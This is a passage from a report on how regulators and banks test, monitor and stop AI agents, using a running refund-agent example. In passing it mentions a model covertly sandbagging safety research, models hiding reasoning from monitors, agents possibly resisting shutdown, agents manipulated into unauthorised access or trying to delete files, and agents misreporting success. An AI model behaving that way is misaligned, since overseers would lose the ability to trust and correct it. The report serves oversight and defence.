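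The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund agent.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | It may refund fees but not change loan terms |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | A customer goes without money the bank owes her |
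| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment tool rejects refunds above £100 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The head of complaints answers for it |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain and repair a failure while it keeps working | Clerks can take over the queue |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Test results and internal audits |

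The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may record what an agent is and is not designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a human should review or suspend it. Without this record, neither the bank nor an examiner can later tell whether the agent has strayed from its purpose.

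But a bank doesn't have to produce one. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It matters in practice because examiners may ask about anything in it. It also helps fill a gap in the OCC's guidance on model risk, which covers how banks check their models but leaves out generative and agentic systems. When the OCC (2026) issued that guidance, it said US agencies planned to request information on how banks use these systems.

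The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. This is sensible for a single agent, because a wrongful refusal is a compliance problem whether a clerk or an agent is responsible. It works less well when six departments use the same model, since each may record its own small risk without anyone adding them up. The OCC does not require banks to aggregate SI risk, although Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's internal reports may cover concentrations.

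### Classifying two agents

Under the framework, a bank may classify an agent by the potential consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, which matter more than its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

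Suppose the bank's refund agent runs on a cheap, basic model, while an advanced model drafts summaries of complaints for managers. The table compares the two systems on the OCC's three main considerations, and on reversibility and scope of permissions, two of the further factors that Morrison Foerster lists.

| Factor | Refund agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | A customer loses money she is owed | A manager reads a misleading summary |
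| Delegated authority | Decides claims and sends payments | Writes text but cannot send it |
| Human oversight | Staff watch and can intervene | A manager reads each draft before using it |
| Reversibility | The bank may never recover a wrong payment | The manager can discard the draft |
| Permissions | Accounts, refund policy and payment tool | Read-only access to complaint files |
| Classification | Higher risk | Lower risk |

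The refund agent belongs in the higher tier even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of 1,000 summaries wrong, or 50 in total. If managers catch nine in ten of those errors, five misleading summaries remain, and none of them moves money. A refund agent that wrongly decides 0.1% of 10,000 claims makes only ten errors, but each one directly affects a customer.

A small change can overturn this ranking. If the payment agent starts reading the assistant's summaries, a drafting error can lead to a wrong refusal with no manager in between. The bank would have to notice that the assistant's role had changed even though its model and tools were the same. For this reason, the framework counts interdependencies as a factor and suggests a new assessment after any material change.

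Cases in the middle are harder to classify because the factors have no assigned weights. An agent that makes 50,000 payments a month of up to £20 each, without review, can do little harm with any one payment but could lose £1 million in a month by repeating an error. One examiner might judge the agent by the single payment and another by the monthly total. The total is the better guide if the agent repeats its mistakes.

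### High-risk categories in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by the field in which they are used. Two groups count as high-risk. The first is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under EU product law. The second is the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, essential services and law enforcement. In finance, the list includes judging an individual's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only narrow or preparatory work that poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people.

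The EU method can reverse the OCC's ranking. Its list normally excludes the refund agent, which can move money, but includes a model that gives a loan officer a credit score, even though the officer makes the decision. Including the model protects loan applicants from a biased score that the officer might accept without question. The method is less effective at identifying agents that are dangerous because of the tools they can use.

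A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. The developer has to show that it manages risks throughout the system's life, controls the quality of its data, and has designed the system for logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the developer sets in advance. For most uses in Annex III, the developer carries out the assessment itself and keeps the documents for the authorities, so the quality of the evidence depends heavily on a company that wants to sell the system.

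The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a bank can launch a credit agent today without a conformity assessment. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so what counts as a significant change will matter for older agents too.

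General-purpose agents fit badly into a system built around intended purpose. An employee might ask the bank's office agent, which normally arranges meetings, to rank 40 job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and under Article 25 a firm that gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties, including the conformity assessment. The bank could acquire those duties through a single request without knowing it, and it would lack much of the information needed to meet them. An agent could also move into a high-risk use through the steps it chooses. While settling an overdraft complaint, the refund agent might work out whether the customer can afford a repayment plan, which starts to resemble a credit assessment.

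The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses, which gives developers a strong reason to write exclusions into their contracts. But a contract does not limit what an agent can do, so the bank should also deny the office agent access to job applications.

### Live testing and the FCA's expectations

The UK has no equivalent list for AI. Instead, the FCA offers to work with firms while they try out their systems. Its *FS25/5* (2025), which summarises responses to the plan for AI Live Testing, says the service gives firms tailored help from the regulator's legal and technical staff to develop, assess and deploy AI in real markets. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) notes that the service is voluntary, and that firms need a working proof of concept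 and must compete for a place.

The FCA worked with Advai, an AI testing specialist, to support the first group of seven participants, which included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. Their projects included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, so a system like the refund agent would have fit among them. The tests cover how to evaluate a system, monitor it in use and manage its risks.

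Part of the aim is to explore what the FCA calls "output-driven validation", which means judging a model by its results. This suits agents, whose inner workings few banks can examine and whose explanations may be unreliable. But in a paper on the proposal, the Royal Statistical Society warned that current measures may not generalise across tasks, that relying on standard benchmarks can mislead, and that small changes can significantly alter a model's performance.

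Live testing gives the FCA early information that quarterly returns don't contain, but only about firms that volunteered and were selected, which are probably better prepared than average. The FCA reported that respondents also wanted the service kept separate from supervision. That separation encourages firms to be candid about failures, but it also keeps some of those failures from their supervisors. The FCA has still made some lessons public, drawing partly on live testing for the examples of good and poor practice it published in October 2026.

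Firms that do not take part must still meet the expectations for agents that the FCA set out on 24 November. Albu reports that a regulated firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. For the refund agent, stress could mean the end of the month, when the database slows down. A bank that tested the agent only in quiet weeks would struggle to show that it understands what controls would manage the risks under those conditions.

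The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. The answers will differ between customers because the regulator's advice to consumers describes several options, including approving each transaction and letting an agent act within set limits (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). If the bank tested its refund agent only on letters that people wrote, the results may not hold as software writes more of the complaints.

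The statement also covers permission to operate. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later, as they change. For example, an app that shows account balances may not need authorisation until its developer adds a button that moves money. The FCA says it will keep assessing agentic services as they change, but the company has to notice first that its product now needs authorisation.

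### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework applies to every sector and asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and equip users to act responsibly.

The framework judges risk much as the OCC does. An organisation considers how well the task tolerates errors, which data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The framework then recommends limiting the agent before relying on its good behaviour, for example by giving it only the tools its task requires.

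Singapore gives the most specific testing advice of the four authorities. It advises organisations to check repeatedly, in realistic conditions, whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. It also advises testing agents individually and together, since a team can behave worse than a single agent.

| Framework | Binding on the firm? | What determines the scrutiny | Evidence before use |
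|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | No, it guides examiners | Consequence, delegated authority and oversight | Whatever the examiner requests, such as a documented purpose and tests in proportion to the risk |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | The field of use | The developer's documents, tests and conformity assessment |
| FCA expectations | Existing rules bind it | The agent's activities and their effect on customers | Proof that the firm understands the agent's autonomy, risks and controls |
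| FCA live testing | No, it is voluntary | Selection by the FCA | Results from supported tests in real markets |
| Singapore | No, it is voluntary | Possible harm, access and reversibility | Repeated tests of single agents and of groups |

The EU mainly asks the developer for evidence, while the other three mainly ask the organisation that uses the agent. A regulator needs evidence from both, because the developer can test the model far more widely but only the bank can test it with the bank's own database and policy. None of the four sets a minimum number of trials or a maximum rate of breaches, so a bank could describe either 50 trials or 50,000 as thorough testing.

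### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the bank tries its refund agent on *n* complaints and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For small rates, the solution is approximately:

*p* = 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%, so the result is compatible with 100 breaches in 10,000 tasks. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the test cannot show that. The last column of the table assumes that a person needs five minutes to check each case.

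| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Breaches still possible in 10,000 tasks | Time to check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 hours |

Risk classification can therefore determine how many trials a test needs. The bank decides what breach rate it could tolerate, given the harm each breach would do, and divides 3 by that rate to get the number of trials. A rate of 1% might be acceptable for the drafting assistant, which would need 300 trials. If the bank wants no more than one wrongful decision per 1,000 claims, the refund agent needs 3,000.

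A test that allows no breaches can fail a good agent. An agent with a true breach rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the bank's limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one breach in 3,000 trials. The bank could instead run about 4,750 trials and allow one breach. This would support the same 0.1% bound, and the good agent would pass 92% of the time.

Whichever rule the bank chooses, it has to choose it before the test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the integrator adjusts the agent's instructions after each failed test without improving the agent, and then tests it again, the agent has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tests. Supervisors should ask how many tests were run, because seeing only the successful one would mislead them.

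The bound also depends on three conditions that are easy to miss:

- The trials must be independent. If the bank runs 30 complaints ten times each, and the agent always treats the same complaint in the same way, it has learned about 30 cases and the bound is 10%.
- The cases must resemble the agent's real work. Complaints from a quiet month say little about the end of a busy one.
- The checkers must recognise a breach when they see it. If they miss half, the bound doubles.

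Testing random cases is also a slow way to find a rare weakness. In the earlier example of an agent that guesses when the database fails, 10 of 10,000 cases were breaches, and 8 of those came from the 200 cases with a failed request. A test on 300 random cases would have only a 26% chance of finding any breach. If the bank deliberately made the database fail, 75 cases would give a 95% chance. But such tests cover only the failures that the bank can foresee. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works.

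### Changes that invalidate a result

A clean result applies only to the system the bank tested. If the integrator gives the refund agent a tool for closing accounts, the bank has no evidence from the 3,000 trials about how the agent will use it. Raising a payment limit also weakens the evidence, because the original limit may have prevented an error in testing from causing harm.

A model update is harder to handle, since it can alter every decision at once and the developer may release several in a year. Repeating the full test each time would take 250 hours of checking. The bank can avoid most of this work by using the same side-by-side comparison that reveals drift. If the old and new versions differ on 60 of the 3,000 complaints, people need to check only those, which takes five hours. Some of the complaints should be new each time, because an integrator that keeps adjusting the agent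 to the same cases will eventually improve its results on those cases but not on others.

Agents that share information are harder to test because one agent's error can spread to the others. Suppose a bank has several dozen refund agents that share a file of notes, and they decide 300 complaints in one test run without a breach. A single bad note could have affected every decision, so as evidence about whether errors spread through the group, the run is closer to one trial than to 300. The bank would need 60 separate runs without this failure, each starting from a clean copy, to show with 95% confidence that it happens in no more than 5% of runs.

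### A better test for the refund agent

A better test would use a complete copy of the refund system, including the agents that sort the mail and make the payments, the shared notes, and a payment tool that records transfers without sending money. Before starting, the bank would write down the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, define a breach, and list which changes will require a new test. Experienced staff would first agree on the right outcome for each of 3,000 randomly chosen past complaints, so that software could mark most of the agents' decisions.

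| Test | Runs | What a clean result supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary complaint in a fresh copy of the system | 3,000 | Breaches in at most 0.1% of ordinary complaints |
| One complaint while the database is failing | 300 | Breaches in at most 1% of such complaints |
| A full day of 500 complaints with shared notes | 60 | A failure across the group on at most 5% of days |
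| The same day with a false note in the shared file | 60 | The false note spreads on at most 5% of such days |

The bank should also test the agents on complaints they cannot properly close, such as a claim with a missing document and a deadline that evening. OpenAI's agents caused the most trouble when their tasks were impossible, and an agent that behaves well on solvable cases may behave differently on unsolvable ones. Software should grade each case using the payment records and the letters sent, since an agent's own report of success may be false.

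Even this test leaves much uncertainty about the group. A failure on 5% of days would mean roughly one bad working day a month, and lowering the bound to 0.5% would take 600 full-day runs. The bank can reduce the damage from failures it missed by starting with a small share of customers and a low payment limit, as Singapore's advice on gradual deployment suggests. The first real complaints then serve as further trials, as long as staff check each one before the payment or refusal goes out.

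## Monitoring and human approval while an agent runs

A test before launch covers only the failures a bank thought of. Others will appear in live use, so the bank also needs runtime monitoring, in which software or people observe the agent while it works. Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can respond in time.

### From a logged action to a pause

At 10:42 the refund agent requests a customer's daily balances from the database, gets no reply and drafts a refusal anyway. The system logs the failed request and the draft. Software keeps a running count of refusals that follow a failed request, and this count is the indicator. There are about ten such refusals on a normal day. The bank's threshold is three within ten minutes, and the count reaches it at 10:50.

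An alert goes to the duty manager in complaints. She opens the three cases, sees that the agent never received the balances, and blocks it from sending refusals until the database recovers. Clerks take over the waiting cases.

The chain can fail at any point, as it did several times at OpenAI. After the 19 July alert, for example, responders took more than five hours to begin the shutdown. A refund agent that handles 500 complaints a day, around the clock, would decide over 100 in that time.

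The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a similar chain, which industry members, not the Bank, proposed. A firm identifies the type of failure, detects it through observable signals, gathers the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls it chose in advance. Choosing them in advance saves time because the duty manager does not have to work out at 10:50 which of the agent's powers she can remove.

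### What a useful log records

The duty manager could diagnose the problem in minutes because the log held more than the agent's final decision. A useful entry has at least six parts:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Resolve a fee complaint under the refund policy | Whether the action served the task |
| Authority | May refuse claims, and may refund up to £100 | Whether the agent stayed within its permission |
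| Tool call | Request for daily balances in March | What the agent tried to do |
| Data used | None, because the request timed out | Whether the agent had grounds for its decision |
| Result | Refusal drafted at 10:42 | What actually happened |
| Approver | Nobody, because the bank required no approval | Whether a person with authority agreed |

The result should come from a system the agent cannot alter, such as the payment ledger or the mail server. If somebody approved the action, the entry should also show what that person saw, because a clerk who read only the agent's summary has not checked the balances.

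In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also suggested recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point and how it interprets success. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the refund agent counts a closed complaint as a success, even though the bank's duty is to pay customers what it owes them. The recorded reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not match the real cause of a decision.

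Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require developers to build high-risk systems, such as an agent that assesses loan applicants, so that they record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the developer and the firm using the system. The article lists exact fields only for certain biometric systems, so the developer of a credit agent has considerable freedom over what to record.

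Article 26 requires the firm to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If an integrator hosts the agent and holds the logs, the firm needs a contract that gives it access. The firm must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The same article requires a firm to suspend a high-risk system, and to notify the developer and the authorities, if the firm has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no numerical threshold, so each firm must decide what evidence is enough. Financial firms can meet the separate duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so the monitoring a bank must do depends largely on how its financial supervisor interprets those older rules.

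### Leading indicators and their thresholds

The bank can use individual log entries as warnings once it knows what is normal. The changes below could come before a breach, but each could also have an innocent cause.

| Indicator | Possible warning | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | The payment tool rejects 12 refunds in a day instead of 4 | The bank raised its fees, so valid refunds are larger |
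| Attempts outside permission | The agent tries to open loan files | Somebody put the wrong file name in its instructions |
| Data access beyond the task | The agent reads 30 accounts to settle one complaint | The customer is a business with 30 accounts |
| Human overrides | Clerks reverse 6% of decisions instead of 2% | A new clerk applies the policy more strictly |
| Unchanged approvals | A clerk approves 200 drafts in a row, each within seconds | The drafts were short and correct |
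| Contact between agents | Two agents with unrelated tasks start to exchange files | The integrator added a feature without telling the bank |

The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends watching for two indicators in particular. Unusual access to tools or data may be a sign of "scope creep", in which an agent goes beyond its task. Approvals without changes may mean that people are rubber-stamping the agent's work, so this indicator measures the reviewers as well as the agent.

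A lower alert threshold detects faults sooner but produces more false alerts. Suppose the payment tool normally blocks an average of four refunds a day, and the blocks are independent. If the bank sets the threshold at ten blocks a day, chance alone will trigger an alert on about three days a year. If it sets the threshold at eight, chance will trigger alerts on about 19 days a year. But if a fault doubles the true rate to eight a day, the bank will detect it after about two days on average with the lower threshold, compared with three or four with the higher one.

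Some events should trigger an alert the first time they occur. For example, a refund agent has no legitimate reason to try to change its own permissions.

The bank can check past breaches to see whether an indicator gives early warning. If overrides rose a week before each group of wrongful refusals, and rarely rose at other times, the figure is worth a supervisor's attention. The bank cannot tell from only two or three breaches.

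### A rule for allowing or blocking each action

Daily counts arrive too late to stop a payment that takes a second. Marín and Chaudhary, whose theoretical proposal to block actions with a high hidden risk came up earlier, want software to apply this test before every action:

Allow *x* if *S*(*x*) ≥ *B*(*x*) + *ε*, where *B*(*x*) = *U*(*x*) + *SB*(*x*) + *RG*(*x*)

- ***x*** is the proposed action, together with the current state of the control system.
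- ***S*(*x*)** is the estimated capacity of the agent to act correctly, given the available evidence.
- ***B*(*x*)** is an estimated upper bound on the risk that nobody can observe directly.
- ***U*(*x*)** is the part of that risk that comes from drift, measured by comparing recent behaviour with a reference period.
- ***SB*(*x*)**, for "structural bias", is the part that comes from treating some groups of people differently from others.
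- ***RG*(*x*)**, for "reality gap", is the part that appears only when the action is seen as one of a series.
- ***ε*** is a safety margin.

The split payments from the earlier example, with invented scores, show how the rule works. Let *S* be 0.90 and *ε* be 0.05. For the first transfer of 9,000, *U* is 0.05, *SB* is 0.02 and *RG* is 0.03. Their sum plus *ε* is 0.15, which is below *S*, so the payment goes through. By the third transfer, the pattern has raised *RG* to 0.85. The total is now 0.97, which exceeds *S*, so the software blocks the payment.

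The proposal also tries to give advance warning. It combines the estimates in an index that runs from −1 to +1 and extends the recent trend in a straight line. If the index falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over 50 actions and the limit is zero, the bank has about 100 more actions to respond. This method suits a gradual decline, but not a model update that changes every decision at once, because there is no trend to extend.

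Several of the rule's assumptions are doubtful. It compares capacity with risk, so both must be on the same scale, and a score of 0.90 must mean the same thing for a refund as for a refusal. Adding the three risks can count one change twice, because a new payment pattern may raise both *U* and *RG*. The drift term measures change from a reference period, so a refund agent that misread the policy from the start would show no drift.

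The bias term can also make bias worse. If the control system already blocks too many refunds for one group of customers, a higher *SB* leads it to block even more. The bank would have to correct the bias separately.

Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed violations, but the penalties they quote suggest the opposite. The part of their system that learns where to set thresholds loses 2 points for a false alarm and 1 point for a miss. Taken alone, these penalties favour raising an alarm only when a violation is more than two-thirds likely. A bank that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a short delay would want to reverse the penalties.

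The paper presents its rule as a design principle rather than a theorem, and its three-part division of risk as a conjecture. According to the paper, some failures, such as an agent hiding its real aims, may not fit this division.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce alerts that are almost all wrong. Suppose a bank's refund agent handles 500 complaints a day and takes about 20 actions on each, for a total of 1,000,000 actions in 100 days, of which 100 are violations. The bank's monitor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted actions. It would therefore flag 95 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 99% of its alerts would be wrong.

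- It catches 95 of the 100 violations.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 permitted actions, or 9,999.
- It therefore raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95, or 0.9%, are real.

The reviewers receive about 100 alerts a day, and on average only one is real. At five minutes each, checking the alerts takes more than eight hours, longer than a full working day. Somebody who has dismissed 105 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real.

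Better detection would hardly help, because catching every violation would add only five real alerts to the same 9,999 false ones. If the bank cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the total number of alerts would fall to about 1,095. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01%.

The bank can also reduce the load by running a second, different check on each alert before a person sees it. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The bank could also sort actions into tiers by risk. Suppose 20,000 of the actions are payments or refusals, including 80 of the 100 violations, and the remaining 980,000 are mostly searches and notes.

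| Arrangement | Alerts people see | Real violations among them | Share real | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all actions | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Second check on every alert | 585 | 86 | 15% | 49 hours |
| Second check on low-risk alerts only | 782 | 93 | 12% | 65 hours |
| Monitor high-risk actions only | 275 | 76 | 28% | 23 hours |

The third arrangement looks best for this bank. It misses only two of the violations that the single monitor caught and saves over 90% of the reviewing time. Ignoring low-risk actions would save even more time, but it would miss early signs such as unusual searches, which may come before a wrongful payment.

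These savings depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both use the same model and the same evidence, the second may wrongly confirm half of the false alarms, and people would still see more than 5,000 alerts. The bank can measure how often the checks make the same mistakes by running both on actions whose correct classification it already knows.

Supervisors should be careful about using the number of alerts to measure risk. A bank with 10,094 alerts may have the same number of violations as one with 275. It is more useful to ask what share of the alerts were real, how long people took to decide, and how the bank estimates what its monitor missed.

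### The Financial Stability Board's approval triggers

An alert prompts a person to check something that seems wrong. An approval trigger is a condition, such as a payment above a set sum, that makes an agent stop and ask a human for approval even if nothing seems wrong. On 15 October 2026 the FSB included such triggers in its final sound practices for AI in finance.

*12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) lists the 12 voluntary practices. Four cover governance across the organisation, and eight cover managing an AI system during its life. The tenth is human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that, under the final version, firms should set clear triggers based on risk and apply more intensive oversight where the risk is higher.

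As examples, the June draft said a human might approve transactions above a certain value, other high-risk actions, and steps outside the agent's original scope. For payments with customers' money, it also suggested that two people approve the payment or that a human make it.

A threshold based on value is easy to apply, but it would miss the refund agent's most likely breach. A wrongful refusal moves no money, so it never reaches the threshold. The bank needs several triggers:

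| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above £100 | One large mistaken payment | Many small mistakes and all refusals |
| Refunds to one customer above £200 in a month | A large payment split into small ones | The same error across many customers |
| A refusal after a failed data request | Decisions based on guesses | Decisions based on wrong data |
| Any task other than a fee complaint | Use of the agent for untested work | Errors in its normal work |

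If these triggers catch 3% of complaints, clerks have 15 cases a day to review. Ten minutes per case is enough to read the file properly and adds up to two and a half hours a day. The agent must also be unable to proceed until a clerk with the authority to refuse has answered.

*全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes two further recommendations. Under "least agency", a firm gives an agent only the permissions and scope its task requires. Each agent should also have a unique identifier, so that logs distinguish it from human users and other agents. Without identifiers, the bank might know that the loan files were opened but not which of its several dozen refund agents opened them.

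An FSB case study supports the emphasis on limited access. As Turner reports, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. Approval triggers might not have stopped this, because they cover only the actions someone thought to list.

The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". Reuters reports that the FSB instead warns in the final text that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Reed and colleagues take a similar view and also reject the comparison with employees.

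### How much people can review

The FSB's guidance lets each firm choose how closely people are involved. The June draft listed six common forms of oversight, including a "kill switch", which lets people halt or limit an agent, and "contestability", which lets customers appeal its decisions. The table shows the other four, which 葉 also lists for the final version.

| Form | What people do | With the refund agent |
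|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | A clerk reads each refund and refusal before it goes out |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI monitor | Software picks out unusual cases for a clerk |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A clerk takes over if the agent's confidence is low |
| Human-in-command | Decide the agent's limits and degree of autonomy | The head of complaints sets its payment limit |

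Human-in-the-loop is the strictest form of human oversight. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on it for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the speech might mark a change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. At a Bank of England roundtable in February, some firms had also questioned whether human-in-the-loop oversight suits agents.

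The main problem is volume. If the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a clerk needs one minute to review each, the bank needs 21 clerks working eight hours a day. Other uses generate far more than people could review. 葉 describes a multinational bank whose agentic system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day. At one second per signal, reviewing them would take nearly 2,800 people working the same hours.

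Speed is another difficulty. The FSB's draft warned that agents might depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene, Reuters reported in June. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, which the draft calls automation bias. To counter this, the FSB recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions. Paying bank clerks by the number of drafts they approve would make the problem worse.

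These are strong arguments against approving every action, but human approval may still be useful. The refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day but makes only 500 decisions, and the triggers above select 15 of those decisions. The FSB's draft accepts human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. People can also approve a rule once instead of each use of it. The Asian Banker describes an FSB case study in which humans approve every rule before deployment.

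A firm can measure whether its review works. The bank could add 50 drafts with known errors to the clerks' queue over a month, and remove them before they are sent. If the clerks catch only 30, their detection rate is about 60%, and the bank should not describe their approval as a reliable safeguard. A regulator could ask for this figure, which is more informative than a statement that a human checks every case.

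### AI systems that monitor agents

As the number of agents grows, firms will rely more on software to watch them. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps and make a mistake at any of them, so another AI agent may have to help monitor those steps. An AI monitor can read every step within seconds and does not get tired. It can also check a refusal against the policy, which a keyword search cannot do.

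But the firm then has to know whether the monitor works. Marín and Chaudhary call this "governing the governor", and note that AI evaluators also add cost and delay. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may misread the refund policy in the same way and approve the result. The firm can reduce this risk by using a different model, giving the monitor direct access to account records, and having people check a random sample of the cases the monitor approved.

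Monitoring also depends on how much of an agent's work is visible. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They can also better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A bank whose monitor mainly reads an agent's reasoning should therefore retest the monitor after each model update, even if the agent's results look the same.

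A monitor that looks for forbidden actions can also miss poor work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described differently, without disclosing this. The company's monitors mostly missed the gap, which was found by comparing results. A bank could use the same method by giving its refund agent pairs of complaints that differ only in an irrelevant detail and checking whether the outcomes differ.

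METR's October 2026 review of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents found gaps in coverage.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools that translate this activity into text. Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

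These tools could reveal things that the agent's actions and written reasoning don't show. But they need access to the model's internal activity, which a bank normally does not have when it buys a model as an online service. The developer would have to run the monitor and report the results to the bank, and the bank would have to explain which behaviour counts as a breach. For now, the bank's best evidence about the refund agent is the record of what the agent did and whether customers received the money they were owed.

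### Stopping an agent safely

A warning from any of these monitors is of little use if the bank cannot stop the agent. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, warns that an agent may run across several platforms and countries, often with no single physical off-switch, and that some agents may resist being shut down. The bank should therefore use controls that do not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as cancelling its login details or having the payment tool reject its requests.

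A complete shutdown is not always necessary. The FSB's draft describes a range of options, from switching a system off to gradually handing its work to people. When the database fails, the duty manager can hold refusals and let the agent keep sorting mail. If she finds that the agent has been reading loan files, she should cut off all its access until somebody knows why.

The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert. Holding a refund for an hour usually does little harm, so the safe default is to wait. Stopping halfway through a set of linked trades could expose a firm to a loss, so a better default for a trading system might be to complete or reverse them within a fixed limit. No single firm could limit or stop trading across a whole market, but Breeden raised the possibility of controls that would do so if faulty AI models caused a crash.

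Pausing an agent is easier if people can do its work. Suppose the bank pauses its refund agent for two days, during which 1,000 new complaints arrive. Its remaining clerks can decide 150 a day, so 700 are still waiting when the pause ends, and some may miss a legal deadline. The duty manager knows this, so she has a reason to hesitate before pausing the agent at the next alert.

The problem may grow because clerks who no longer handle complaints lose practice. 葉 reports that the FSB's final guidance warns of this loss of skill. The bank can measure the problem by switching the agent off on an ordinary day, timing the shutdown, and counting how many complaints the clerks decide correctly. A supervisor can ask when the bank last did this and what happened.

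## Incident reports and comparison across firms

Suppose 40 banks run their refund agents on the same model, and the developer updates it at the end of March. After the update, when a payment limit blocks a refund, an agent occasionally tries to send the money from an account it has no permission to use, instead of passing the case to a clerk. The banks' controls stop every attempt, so each one is a near miss. Each bank counts two attempts in April. No bank investigates, because each does so only when its count reaches five, even though the 40 banks together have recorded 80 attempts.

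A single bank that averages one attempt a month has little reason to worry when it sees two. If attempts are independent, it will see two or more in about one month in four. But chance is a very poor explanation when the count doubles at many banks at once.

| Banks in the total | Normal monthly total | Total in April | Chance of a total this high if nothing has changed |
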